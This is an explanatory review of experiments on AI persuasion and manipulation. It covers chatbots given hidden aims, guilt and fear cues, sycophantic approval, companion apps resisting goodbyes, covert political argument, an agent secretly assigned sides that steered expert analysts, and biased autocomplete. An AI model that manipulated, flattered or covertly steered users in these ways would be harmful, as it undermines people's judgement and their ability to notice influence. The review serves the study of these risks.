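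In health, the non-explicit version of Gemini strengthened fewer beliefs than the cards did. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), Google DeepMind's summary of the study, reports that the AI was least effective on health. This is weak evidence that people are hard to influence about their health. The health cards looked like reviews from people who had tried the supplements, and they changed more minds than the policy cards did. Participants also found the health chatbot less knowledgeable and more repetitive than the others.

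The cards used for comparison were one-sided too, so the odds ratios for the other results show what a chatbot added to one-sided reading. The study did not include a group that received balanced information or a group that received no information.

In 22 of 24 comparisons, people in India also changed their views or acted on them at a different rate from people in the UK or the US. In the health and policy experiments, they were more willing to commit themselves and their money, though fewer of them strengthened their beliefs. These comparisons pool people who read the cards with people who chatted with Gemini, so they show that countries differ in how readily people change their views or act on them, but not whether Gemini had more influence in one country than in another.

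### Did the manipulative cues make the difference?

Akbulut and colleagues also counted how often Gemini used any of eight manipulative cues, including appeals to guilt or fear, false urgency, and blaming or maligning another group. In the policy experiments, Gemini used at least one cue in 30.3 percent of its responses under explicit steering and in 8.8 percent under non-explicit steering, when it had only a goal to pursue.

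A second language model did the counting, and the researchers checked its verdicts in several ways. It was right on 94.8 percent of the clear examples that outside experts had labelled. It matched people's labels only 57.3 percent of the time on a harder set, built from responses that an earlier version of the judge had flagged.

Finally, the researchers had experts label a small sample of the hard cases. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, the experts' agreement was 0.15 with the judge and −0.046 with laypeople. Akbulut and colleagues think the judge has captured a more stable standard than laypeople have. They may be right, but 0.15 is very low, and it suggests that even experts would struggle to agree with one another about borderline cases. The exact rates are therefore rough. The difference between 30.3 and 8.8 percent is more reliable because the same judge scored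 both groups.

When a language model played the user, the rates roughly doubled, to 64.5 and 22.3 percent. Testing models only on simulated users could therefore mislead developers about how often the models manipulate real people. Gemini used cues in 1.9 percent of responses when instructed to help the simulated user decide without favouring either side.

In the policy experiments, explicit steering more than tripled the rate at which Gemini used manipulative cues such as guilt, fear and blame, but none of the four outcomes differed significantly between the two groups that chatted with it. This is the main evidence for the study's conclusion that propensity (how often a model uses such cues) doesn't consistently predict efficacy.

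Explicit steering worked better on three of the eight outcomes in finance and health, including both belief measures in health. More frequent cues might explain this, but the researchers had checked the judge only on policy conversations and didn't count cues in finance or health.

They also looked at individual cues. People were less likely to move towards Gemini's side in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to in conversations where it maligned a group or cast doubt on what others had told them. These are correlations, and the analysis did not correct for the number of tests. Gemini may have appealed to guilt because people were already resisting.

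The efficacy measure can't separate persuasion from manipulation. Suppose one person moves money into the steady fund because Gemini explained how spreading an investment reduces risk, and another does so because Gemini exaggerated the danger of a crash. The measure counts both as flipped beliefs. It also includes any benefit of being able to ask questions, which the card readers couldn't do.

Adding a group that talks to a chatbot with the same hidden goal, but which can use only accurate and relevant reasons, could help to separate the two. Any additional effect of the manipulative version would then come from the cues. The non-explicit group comes close to this, but Gemini still used cues in about one response in eleven.

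### Advice with a hidden aim

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used a better control group for this purpose, because the people in it also talked to an AI assistant. The 233 participants each made three imaginary decisions. Some chose products such as a fitness tracker or a weight-loss medication, and others decided how to handle emotional problems such as a fight with a close friend. Each decision had four options, one designed to be the best and three designed to be harmful, such as a product that didn't exist or a response based on self-blame.

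One assistant was neutral and tried to help. A second secretly aimed to promote one of the harmful options, and a third had the same aim plus a set of established psychological tactics. People rated the options before and after the conversation.

PNAS published the latest version of the study in September 2026. According to Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026), the assistants with a hidden aim raised the odds of preferring the inferior option roughly five- to eightfold, a shift of up to 38 percentage points in the financial decisions and 20 in the emotional ones. Between 76 and 87 percent of the people who used these assistants still called them helpful, compared with 97.5 and 87.2 percent for the neutral assistant.

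The earlier version counted how often people switched to a harmful option. In the financial decisions, they did so 61 percent of the time with the second assistant and 60 percent with the third. The figure for the neutral assistant was 28 percent in the results but 36 percent in the abstract, so the exact gap is uncertain. In the emotional decisions, the rate was 42 percent with both the second and third assistants and 13 percent with the neutral one.

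In both versions, adding psychological tactics to the hidden aim had little or no further effect. This fits the policy results from Google DeepMind. An adviser may cause most of the harm by choosing which option to recommend and which facts to mention, neither of which requires making the person feel guilty.

The researchers had decided in advance which option was best, so they could also count a switch to another option as a bad outcome. Akbulut and colleagues couldn't do that for opinions about railways. However, participants lost nothing if they chose the wrong fitness tracker, because it was imaginary.

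Evidence Investor's *When AI financial advice misleads by design* (2026) describes another experiment, in which 3,700 people chose between two funds that tracked the same index, one of which paid more in every possible outcome. When a chatbot promoted the worse fund, the share of people who chose the better one fell from 64 to 34 percent. Telling people that the bank had a financial interest in their choice made no difference. By the disclosure test, this influence would count as legitimate because it still worked after disclosure, even though it led more people to choose the worse fund. Perhaps people couldn't work out what the bank's interest implied about the advice.

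Experts may follow an AI adviser too. Wright (2026), in *Expert Judgement Can Be Easily Hacked by AI, Anthropic Study Finds*, reports that 86 percent of the professional analysts in an Anthropic trial followed the advice of the company's model Claude.

### Flattery and long goodbyes

An assistant can also affect a decision by agreeing with a plan the user already had. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng and colleagues compared 11 AI models with people and found that the models approved of users' actions about 50 percent more often, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone.

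They then ran two experiments with 1,604 people in total. In one, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who received sycophantic replies became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to take steps to repair the relationship. They also rated the replies as better, trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again.

This is a change in intention, and it could harm someone who never used the chatbot, such as the friend who doesn't get an apology. The experiments didn't establish how many of these friendships stayed broken. But training on ratings like these would reward the replies that made users less willing to make up with their friends.

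Companion apps, which simulate a friend or partner, can affect when users decide to stop talking. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), De Freitas and colleagues examined 1,200 farewells on six popular apps. The apps answered around 40 percent of them with an emotional tactic, such as making the user feel guilty for leaving or hinting at something they would miss.

In experiments with 3,300 American adults, these replies increased engagement after people said goodbye by up to 14 times. People stayed mainly because they were curious or angry, and enjoyment didn't explain the effect. Some wrote back to object, so a longer conversation doesn't always mean the user wanted one.

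Unlike in the policy experiments, the manipulative cue seems to matter here. This is probably because the tactic only has to get one more message, which a guilty or irritated person can send without changing their mind about anything. However, people who noticed the manipulation were more inclined to leave the app for good.

### AI against expert persuaders

Open argument can change people's views a great deal without any hidden aim. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI models with skilled human persuaders. Participants rated a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI without being told which, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a nonpolitical topic.

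In the first two of the team's four experiments, AI moved people by about 13.9 points more than the control conversation. None of the human groups came close:

| Persuaders | Effect, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

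The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours and could earn bonuses of up to £1,000. For the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place.

AI's main advantage was the amount it could write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write at a human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. These limits also reduced the number of checkable claims it made per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across all groups, the number of claims predicted the size of the effect very closely.

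Although the AI seemed to persuade people rationally, with facts and arguments, they mostly couldn't recognise false claims and so couldn't reject them. Their suspicion that a partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the claims were inaccurate, and accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive. Someone who reads dozens of claims in a quarter of an hour has little chance to examine them, so an AI could get round people's judgement by giving them more claims than they can assess.

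The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control group, those who had talked to professional fundraisers gave 6.6 pence more on average, and those who had talked to AI gave 21.3 pence more. The fundraisers came from a company that had raised money for the same charity for seven years, though they may have been more used to asking for donations door to door than by text chat.

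These gaps are large compared with the effects of most political communication. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports experiments with 19,145 people in which language models were also more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

All of these participants had conversations that researchers had arranged. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built an assistant similar to ChatGPT and had people use it for four weeks to build trust in it. They then randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for the next eight weeks.

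The first group kept the ordinary assistant. The second group's assistant had secret instructions to argue against each person's view on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. The third group also kept the ordinary assistant, but at the end each person had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

The eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. Support for a payment of $1,500 a month shifted by 1 percentage point after the covert argument and by 21 after the open conversation. The plausible range for the covert shift in support is −1.6 to 3.7 points, so the effect may have been zero.

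One reason is that the assistant seldom had an opportunity to bring up basic income. It mentioned the subject in only about 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of the group never saw a mention. This happened even though the researchers chose a subject related to work and money and, after five weeks, added economic news and suggested topics to the app.

The rarity of covert arguments can't explain the whole difference. The instructions raised the share of people who received one by 51 percentage points. If the whole effect came from those people, it was about 0.07 standard deviations for each of them (0.034 ÷ 0.51), still only a fifth of the open conversation's effect. A passing mention is also a much weaker argument. The sentences about basic income totaled a median of 54 words in a covert conversation, compared with 212 in an open one.

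Timing probably also contributed. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately afterwards, while many people in the covert group had last seen an argument weeks earlier. Among people whose conversations had given an opening for the subject in the last 24 hours, the covert effect was 0.099, nearly three times the overall figure, but these people had selected themselves by what they chose to talk about.

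Velez and colleagues conclude that experiments with arranged conversations probably overstate the danger to democracy. That is reasonable for politics, because few people ask a chatbot about basic income, and a chatbot that keeps mentioning it seems odd. After the eight weeks, people in the covert group were already slightly more likely to think the assistant was trying to persuade them and slightly less willing to keep using it.

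The study is less reassuring about advice. When the nurse asks which job to take, she raises the subject herself, so her assistant doesn't have to wait for an opening. In a part of the study closer to her situation, researchers paid people during the first four weeks to discuss social media with the assistant, which was instructed to present social media favourably to some of them. This moved attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations, about five times the effect of the covert campaign, and 0.101 remained three weeks later.

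### The results together

Most of the large effects come from measurements that researchers took immediately after a conversation about the very thing they were measuring.

| Outcome | Study | Compared with | Result | When measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief: best way to invest | Akbulut and colleagues | One-sided cards | 62 to 65 percent switched, against 35 percent | Immediately |
| Belief: view of a policy | Hackenburg and colleagues | Unrelated chat | 12.9 points, then 1.9 | Immediately, then after 5 to 10 months |
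| Belief: basic income, covert argument | Velez and colleagues | Ordinary assistant | 1 point | After eight weeks of use |
| Belief: basic income, open argument | Velez and colleagues | Unrelated chat | 21 points | Immediately |
| Intention: preferred option in an imaginary decision | Sabour and colleagues | Neutral assistant | Up to 38 points (money) or 20 (emotions) towards the worse option | Immediately |
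| Intention: repairing a conflict | Cheng and colleagues | Less agreeable replies | Less willing | Immediately |
| Action: signing a petition | Akbulut and colleagues | One-sided cards | 39 to 40 percent, against 34 percent | Immediately |
| Action: investing a bonus | Akbulut and colleagues | One-sided cards | 60 to 62 percent, against 52 percent | Immediately |
| Action: giving to charity | Hackenburg and colleagues | Unrelated chat | 21.3 pence more of £1, then no detectable effect | Immediately, then after 4.5 months |
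| Action: staying after a goodbye | De Freitas and colleagues | Ordinary farewells | Up to 14 times as much activity | Immediately |

The rows use different scales. The fund result is whether people who started on the other side switched, while the 12.9 points are the average movement for everyone on a 100-point scale. The comparison groups also differ, and a chatbot will appear more powerful when compared with an unrelated chat than with cards that argue for the same side.

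### What short, paid studies can show about lasting change

These randomised experiments are good evidence that the systems caused the differences, but they can't show how often such conversations happen in ordinary life, because the researchers paid people to have them. The stakes were also small. Someone who would give 20 pence to charity after a chat might not set up a monthly payment, and someone who picks a bad imaginary product might read reviews before buying a real one.

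Participants may also report the change they think the researchers want. Hackenburg and colleagues can partly answer this objection because they contacted people again up to ten months later. Those who had talked to AI were still 1.9 points closer to its position, which is hard to explain as a wish to please the researchers. But the initial effect of the same conversations was 12.9 points, so about 85 percent of it had disappeared. The smaller effect of the human persuaders was no longer detectable.

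*AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* also found effects that lasted for up to 21 days. Conversations with an AI made people less confident in their political beliefs, but the researchers found no sign that an AI arguing for someone's existing view made them more confident.

A single conversation that fades could still matter if people have many of them. Suppose each one adds $d$ points, and a share $r$ of the accumulated effect survives until the next. After many conversations, the total approaches

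$$\frac{d}{1 - r}.$$

With one conversation every ten months, $d$ would be 12.9 and $r$ about 0.15, so the total would be about 15 points, little more than after the first conversation. If people talked every week and 90 percent of the effect survived each week, the formula would give 129 points on a 100-point scale. Later conversations would therefore have to change people's views less than the first, but nobody has measured how much less. Velez and colleagues surveyed people every week and found no clear build-up, but most of their participants received only a few brief arguments in eight weeks.

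The experiments also focus on particular opinions and choices. None lasted long enough to show whether people's broader goals changed, so they don't directly test the agency loss that Mitelut and colleagues predict.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, points out that the persuasive power AI has shown in experiments hasn't visibly appeared in the wider world, though every political campaign could use it. The eight-week experiment helps explain why, since a persuader has to get people's attention before it can change their minds. But an effect of one or two points would be very hard to see without a control group, and we don't have one for the millions of people who already ask chatbots what to do.

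## Do people notice when an AI system has influenced their decisions?

Two sets of experiments suggest that people often can't reliably report whether an AI system has influenced them. In one, professional analysts let an AI system settle most of their decisions and seldom mentioned it afterwards. In the other, people's opinions moved towards those of a writing assistant, and most people didn't realise the assistant was biased. This makes influence hard to measure outside experiments, because there is no control group for the millions of people who ask chatbots what to do.

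### Fifty analysts and a coin

An AI agent is a system that carries out whole tasks, such as writing and running the code for a statistical analysis. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that an expert using an agent still makes the decisions that matter. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, 2026) tested this assumption in a randomised trial with 50 specialists in causal inference, the branch of statistics that deals with cause and effect. Each analysed a dataset with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

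According to 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！* (2026), a Chinese article about the trial, all the analysts had passed a test of causal inference, and 90 percent rated themselves proficient or expert. They worked for an imaginary farming cooperative whose board had to decide whether to extend an advisory service to more farms or close it. The board wanted the service to raise productivity by about 3 to 4 percent, but it hadn't said how to measure productivity. The analysts therefore had to make four decisions, each with two defensible options:

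- measure the crop per hectare, or the crop for a given operating cost;
- compare how farms changed over time, or compare their levels and adjust for other differences;
- estimate the benefit for the farms that had enrolled, or for the whole membership;
- count every farm equally, or give more weight to farms that produce more.

Any of these choices could change the estimated benefit by several percentage points, enough to move it across the board's threshold. The fifth decision was what to recommend.

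For each analyst and each decision, a coin flip set which option the agent would favour, and the agent received this choice in hidden instructions. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German account of the trial, explains that the instructions also told the agent to stay honest, leave the data alone and change its mind if the data clearly pointed the other way.

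An agent and an analyst might agree only because both learned from the same textbooks. Setting the agent's preference by coin flip rules out that explanation. If people then choose an option more often when the agent favours it, the agent's preference must have caused the difference, unless it arose by chance.

### Where the 72 points come from

Across the four analytical decisions, 86 percent of the analysts' choices matched the agent's side. Without any influence, about 50 percent would have matched by chance, because a coin flip determined which side the agent took.

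To measure the agent's effect, Herdağdelen and colleagues compared how often people chose one of the options, A, under each result of the coin flip:

$$\text{effect} = P(\text{A} \mid \text{agent favours A}) - P(\text{A} \mid \text{agent favours B}).$$

If people choose A 86 percent of the time when the agent favours it and 14 percent of the time when it doesn't, the agent's effect is 72 percentage points. If A were the more popular option and the figures were 96 and 24 percent, the effect would still be 72 points, because subtracting the second figure from the first removes the influence of A's popularity.

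The 72 and 86 percent figures are consistent if nobody picks an option just to spite the agent. In 72 percent of the decisions, the coin determined the outcome, because the analyst would have chosen whichever option the agent favored. In the other 28 percent, the analyst would have chosen the same option regardless, and the coin matched that choice half the time. Those matches add 14 percentage points to the 72, for a total of 86 percent.

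The trial had four main measures, which Herdağdelen and colleagues had registered publicly:

| What the agent's side might affect | Effect, in percentage points | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of option in the four analytical decisions | 72 | below 0.001 |
| Final recommendation | 17 | 0.069 |
| Recommending a policy that conflicts with one's own estimate | 23 | 0.110 |
| Abandoning a side one has already taken | 53 | below 0.001 |

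A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the agent had no effect. The second and third results have p-values above the usual cutoff of 0.05, so they could plausibly be chance. If the estimate for the recommendation follows a bell curve, its p-value implies a 95 percent range from about −1 to 35 points, so the agent may have had no direct effect on the recommendation or quite a large one.

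But the agent could also affect the recommendation indirectly, through the four earlier decisions. In an analysis they hadn't planned in advance, Herdağdelen and colleagues used only the agent's four randomly assigned sides to predict whether an analyst would recommend extending the service or closing it. Their predictions were right 82 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent for always guessing the more common recommendation. The skill score, which corrects for that base rate, is (0.82 − 0.61) / (1 − 0.61), or about 0.54. An analyst could therefore weigh the final evidence independently and still reach a conclusion that the agent's assigned sides had made likely.

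The last row covers analysts who had already taken a side. When the agent argued for the other side, they switched 60 percent of the time. The 53-point effect implies that they switched only about 7 percent of the time when the agent agreed with them. In 77 percent of the decisions, though, the agent gave its view before the analyst had taken a position, and KIberblick reports that many of these analysts probably had no opinion yet. Like the nurse who has never weighed a career against living near her parents, they would have had no earlier view against which to notice a change.

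### What the analysts remembered

After the task, the analysts recalled most of their decisions accurately, and 52 percent rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When Herdağdelen and colleagues asked them to justify their choices, 77 percent repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word. Only 15 percent mentioned the agent in any answer. None suspected that someone had assigned the agent its views. Analysts who had followed the agent every time were as confident as the rest.

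These figures don't show that 85 percent of the analysts were unaware of the agent's influence, because the question was why they had made their choices. A doctor who prescribes a drug on a colleague's advice will usually explain what the drug does, and may not think to mention the colleague. Nearly half of the analysts also didn't rate the recommendation as more theirs than the agent's. Some people may have known more than they volunteered, as with the switched photographs in studies of choice blindness.

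The written justifications are still a poor record of the agent's influence. Someone reading them would conclude that the agent hardly mattered, even though its randomly assigned preferences had determined most of the analysis. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, concludes that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture of its influence.

Expertise didn't obviously help. According to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), another Chinese account, neither research experience, education, self-rated skill nor trust in AI reliably changed the effect. But the trial had little chance of detecting such differences, because it included only 50 people and nearly all of them usually followed the AI agent. *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence* (Requarth, 2026) describes older research that points the same way. Estate agents' valuations moved towards a false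 price as much as students' did, though the estate agents largely denied being influenced by it.

*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) found that experts did somewhat better. Twenty professionals thought aloud while using an AI agent on a data-science test that a large American company gives to job applicants. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were also more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts were more willing to get less done so they could check the agent's work.

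The two results are compatible because an expert can catch an invalid solution by finding the error in it, and measuring the crop per hectare is not an error. An analyst who checks the agent's work for mistakes will find none and may never ask why the agent chose that measure.

### Was it reasonable to follow the agent?

The result can be a concern even though both options were defensible. Letting an assistant pick between two equally good methods doesn't make any single choice worse, but the choices together helped determine whether the cooperative would keep its service. A board that hires an expert to make such choices also expects them to reflect the expert's view of its situation.

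The analysts also had some reason to trust the agent. Eleven others chose to work without AI. IT之家 reports that 55 percent of the analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6 percent of those done with it. That would be 6 of 11 and 3 of 50. The median time was 90 minutes without the agent and 65 with it. Because the eleven chose not to use AI, they may have differed from the others in skill or motivation, so this comparison is much weaker than the one based on coin flips. But if the agent does prevent that many errors, a sensible person might well give weight to its opinion on everything else.

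From the analyst's point of view, then, deferring may have been reasonable. The agent's preferences carried no information only because a coin flip had set them, which nobody could have guessed. But being good at code is a different skill from knowing whether a cooperative should care more about land or costs. In 39 percent of the decisions, people neither took a position nor asked about alternatives, so they weren't judging whether the agent's opinion was worth following.

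The sample of 50 people is small, but the main effect is far too large for that to explain it. Even if each analyst's four decisions counted as one observation, chance would typically move the share only about 7 points from 50 percent, and the observed share was 36 points away. The small sample is a better reason to doubt the results for the recommendation.

Herdağdelen and colleagues also registered their plan only after the first 17 analysts had started. Researchers register plans in advance so that they can't choose a favorable analysis after seeing the results. The late registration is less of a concern here because few reasonable analyses would reduce 86 percent to 50, and the team reported that two of its four registered effects were not statistically significant.

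It is less certain how far the result extends. The trial used one task with invented data, and the analysts knew the methods but were new to farming. Nearly a third of them had at most two years of professional experience in analysis. Unlike most agents, this one also had instructions to take sides.

Even when the researchers assigned the agent no views, it chose the same five options in 91 percent of runs. If human analysts were evenly and independently divided on five such questions, any particular combination would occur about 3 percent of the time (one in 32). IT之家 also reports the researchers' warning that many teams using the same model could produce a false consensus. Ten reports that agree would look like strong evidence, although most of the agreement might come from one model's tendencies.

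### Manipulation, persuasion or deferral

新智元 reports that the economist Alex Imas, who works at Google DeepMind, regards the result as a classic case of subconscious manipulation. Whether it was manipulation depends on the definition. Google DeepMind's own definition requires that the AI bypass or weaken people's reasoning. The agent doesn't seem to have done that, because it gave honest and relevant arguments that a specialist could examine and reject.

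The answer is different under Susser and colleagues' account. The analysts thought they were hearing an adviser's opinion, but somebody had fixed that opinion in advance and hidden this from them. Klenk's account is harder to apply. The agent was told to give honest reasons and stick to the data, which counts against indifference, but it was also told to argue for whichever side the coin had chosen. It rarely explained why a competent analyst might disagree. The researchers wrote that its influence lay in "making the case for only one option".

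The analysts may have weighed the agent's arguments and been persuaded, or they may have deferred, accepting its suggestions so they could get on with the work. Those who deferred may have picked up the arguments later, when a researcher asked for reasons. Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open which happened. It was probably some of each, and is most accurately described as one-sided persuasion by the agent combined with a good deal of deferral by the analysts. The researchers' concealment makes this manipulation only on the hidden-influence account.

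Even that charge wouldn't apply to an ordinary agent with its own consistent preferences, because nobody is using those preferences to hide a plan. Its users could still be just as mistaken about where their decisions came from.

### Suggestions that finish the sentence

The analysts at least knew they were getting advice. An autocomplete assistant is less conspicuous because it suggests the next few words as someone writes and lets them accept the suggestion with a key press.

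In *Interacting with next-phrase suggestions* (2022), people wrote film reviews with a system whose suggestions favoured either praise or criticism. Some didn't realise that every suggestion had leaned the same way until the interviewer told them about the bias. One had noticed that the suggestions were negative but thought the system knew the film was bad. Writers were more likely to notice the bias when it clashed with their own opinion.

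*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) measured how an AI writing assistant affects people's opinions. The researchers asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society, and gave some of them an assistant set up to argue one side. The assistant changed the opinions people expressed in their posts, as judged by 500 other people, and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

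A larger study, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci et al., 2026), followed in *Science Advances* in March 2026. It included two experiments with 2,582 people in total. Participants wrote about a political or social question while an assistant offered biased suggestions, then answered a survey about their attitudes. The topics included the death penalty, standardised testing in schools and voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes.

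Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* reports that participants' attitudes moved roughly half a point towards the assistant's position on a scale from 1 to 5. Most participants noticed neither the bias nor its effect on them. The shift was much larger than Velez and colleagues found after eight weeks of covert argument about basic income. A likely reason is that everyone in the autocomplete study had to write about the subject.

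Williams-Ceci and colleagues tested whether the writing itself mattered by showing some people similar suggestions as ordinary text. The writing assistant influenced people more than the text did. *Reactive Writers* (2026) describes a mechanism that fits this result. In this account, suggestions direct a writer's attention because they appear just as she is deciding what to say next. When she rewrites one in her own tone and adds her own experience, the assistant's framing of the issue becomes part of her reasoning. The study wasn't designed to establish causes, but this account, if correct, would help explain why people fail to recognise an outside influence in a text they remember writing.

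Scientific American reports that attitudes shifted even among people who used none of the suggested text, so accepting the suggestions can't fully explain the effect. These people had still read the suggestions, and people can absorb an idea without using the sentence that expressed it. The size of their shift is hard to interpret, though, because people who reject every suggestion are not a random group.

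Some evidence also suggests that people can resist AI influence. In *Evaluating Human Sensitivity to Gender Biased AI-Generated Content* (2026), people judged statements about men and women based on Google's autocomplete predictions. Their overall agreement stayed stable whether the statements were attributed to AI or to people, which the researchers interpreted as a sign of some awareness. These statements were strongly biased, and crude stereotypes are easier to recognise than a series of reasonable-sounding points about school tests. The experiment also tested the effect of labelling statements as AI or human, so it doesn't show how people would respond to biased help with their own writing.

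### Why warnings failed

Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned some participants about the assistant's bias before they wrote and told others about it afterwards. Neither message significantly reduced the shift in attitudes. Unsung's *Their attitudes about the issues still shifted* quotes the paper's explanation that the messages resembled ones in real AI products.

The result doesn't prove that the messages had no effect, and a more specific warning might do better. But a general warning would fail because it doesn't give people the information they need to correct for the bias. Suppose a woman rates her support for standardised testing at 3.5 after writing with the assistant, and would have said 3 without it. To correct her rating, she has to know which way the assistant pushed her and how far, and a warning that the assistant may be biased includes neither. She has no earlier rating to compare,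 because she never wrote one down and may never have had a settled opinion. She can only consult her present view, which seems reasonable to her partly because of the arguments she has just read.

Another problem with warning her afterwards is that she already has reasons for her opinion, and some of them may be good. An argument isn't false just because a biased system suggested it, so she has no clear obligation to give it up. The warning would need to tell her what the assistant left out.

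People may also think a warning applies to someone else. A neuroscientist told Requarth that she wasn't worried about AI influencing her thinking when it helped with her grant proposals, because her "mind is active". But the analysts' minds were also active, since they ran the analysis, remembered their decisions and could give competent reasons for them.

### What user reports can detect

Users do notice some kinds of influence. In De Freitas and colleagues' experiments with companion apps, some people wrote back to object when an app tried to stop them leaving. Ratings in Sabour and colleagues' study of advisers with a hidden aim suggest that obvious tactics put people off more generally. Nonalgorithmic reports that 86.8 percent of participants making financial decisions called the adviser with only a hidden aim helpful, compared with 78.9 percent for the adviser that also used psychological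 tactics. For emotional decisions, the figures were 86.5 and 75.6 percent.

People rated the advisers lower for using the tactics, even though the tactics had added little or nothing to the advisers' influence. In the emotional decisions, the hidden aim alone made people much more likely to choose a harmful option but barely lowered the advisers' ratings.

Complaints are therefore worth investigating because they may reveal pressure that a company has missed, but a lack of complaints is very weak evidence that a system doesn't influence its users' decisions. The analysts saw nothing to complain about, and neither did most of the people whose writing assistant influenced their opinions. If a company removed only the tactics that users reported, it would keep the ones they didn't notice, and further training could make those more common.

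## How can manipulation be detected in real conversations?

Users often don't notice an AI system's influence, so researchers have to look for it in what the system writes or in what people do after reading it. Checking what the system writes is much faster, because a developer can rerun an automated test after every change to a model, whereas an experiment with people may take weeks. In *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk on research at the UK AI Security Institute, Gausen describes five kinds of evaluation, listed here roughly from least to most demanding.

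| Method | What researchers can see | What they can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed test prompts | How different models answer the same message | Later turns, or any effect on a person |
| Simulated users | How a model behaves as a conversation develops | Whether a real person would have gone along with it |
| Expert testing | Failures that a skilled tester can provoke | How often those failures happen in ordinary use |
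| Usage logs | What real users and the system wrote | What users would otherwise have thought or done |
| Randomised trials with people | The average effect on beliefs and decisions | Which individuals the system influenced |

Gausen argues that automated tests can show when a model produces persuasive arguments, but that the effect of those arguments depends on who reads them, in what setting and how often. The institute's team therefore regards randomised trials as the gold standard.

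### Fixed test prompts

*DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) is an early set of fixed prompts that tests chatbots for "dark patterns", a term from web design for features that lead people to act against their own intentions. The study sent 660 prompts to 14 models and had three of them judge all the replies. The prompts covered six categories, including favouring the developer's own products, posing as a friend, and changing the meaning of a text while summarising it.

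The judges found a dark pattern in 48 percent of replies on average, with models ranging from 30 to 61 percent. These models are now several generations old. Kran and colleagues designed the prompts to provoke dark patterns, so the 48 percent is not an estimate of everyday behaviour. One category also included helping a user write misinformation, which may harm other people but doesn't manipulate the user. The judges also had biases, with the Gemini judge more lenient than the others about Gemini models promoting Google.

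*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether assistants support their users' agency. It covered six behaviours, such as asking clarifying questions and leaving important decisions to the user, and used a language model to write 500 test messages for each. A second model scored each reply by deducting points from ten. For example, if a student asked for guidance but not the answer, an assistant lost seven points for giving the answer and four for asking no guiding questions.

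In the test closest to the nurse's situation, a user asks the assistant to make a major life decision, promises to act on its answer, and gives a reason why it should decide, such as stress. The 25 models averaged 39 percent, with Anthropic's models averaging 60 percent and xAI's 18 percent. The typical reply expressed some hesitation but still recommended what to do.

Another test checked whether assistants respected unusual values. For example, a user who cares a great deal about palindromes might have to choose between a palindrome and more money. Anthropic's models supported agency most overall but scored lowest on this test, at 25 percent, because they tended to steer users towards the conventional benefit. A low score is hard to interpret, since a good friend might also mention the money.

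People disagree about such cases as well. When 468 people marked 900 of the replies, each person's marks agreed only weakly with the average of everyone else's (0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement). The model's marks agreed more closely with the human average (0.58). The model is therefore a reasonable substitute for a panel of people, although the panel's marks may themselves be wrong.

Scores can also change quickly between versions, so an old result is a poor guide to the assistant someone is using today. On a test of whether assistants decline to act as a user's partner or close friend, several Claude 3.5 models scored about 90 percent, while the Claude 4 models scored between 12 and 24 percent.

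### Simulated users

Testing how an assistant responds when a user pushes back takes more than one message. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to play users in conversations of up to six turns. Each simulated user has a background, a goal and instructions to apply pressure at certain points. For example, a user choosing between a design course and a programming course might ask the assistant to decide, then mention in the third turn that the enrolment deadline is close.

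Researchers tested ten recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, in 48,540 conversations. On agency and purpose, the models showed the desired behaviour in 56 percent of the tests for desired behaviour, and avoided the harmful behaviour in only 44 percent of the tests for harmful behaviour. In one conversation, a user was weighing two jobs, and the assistant began by recommending one.

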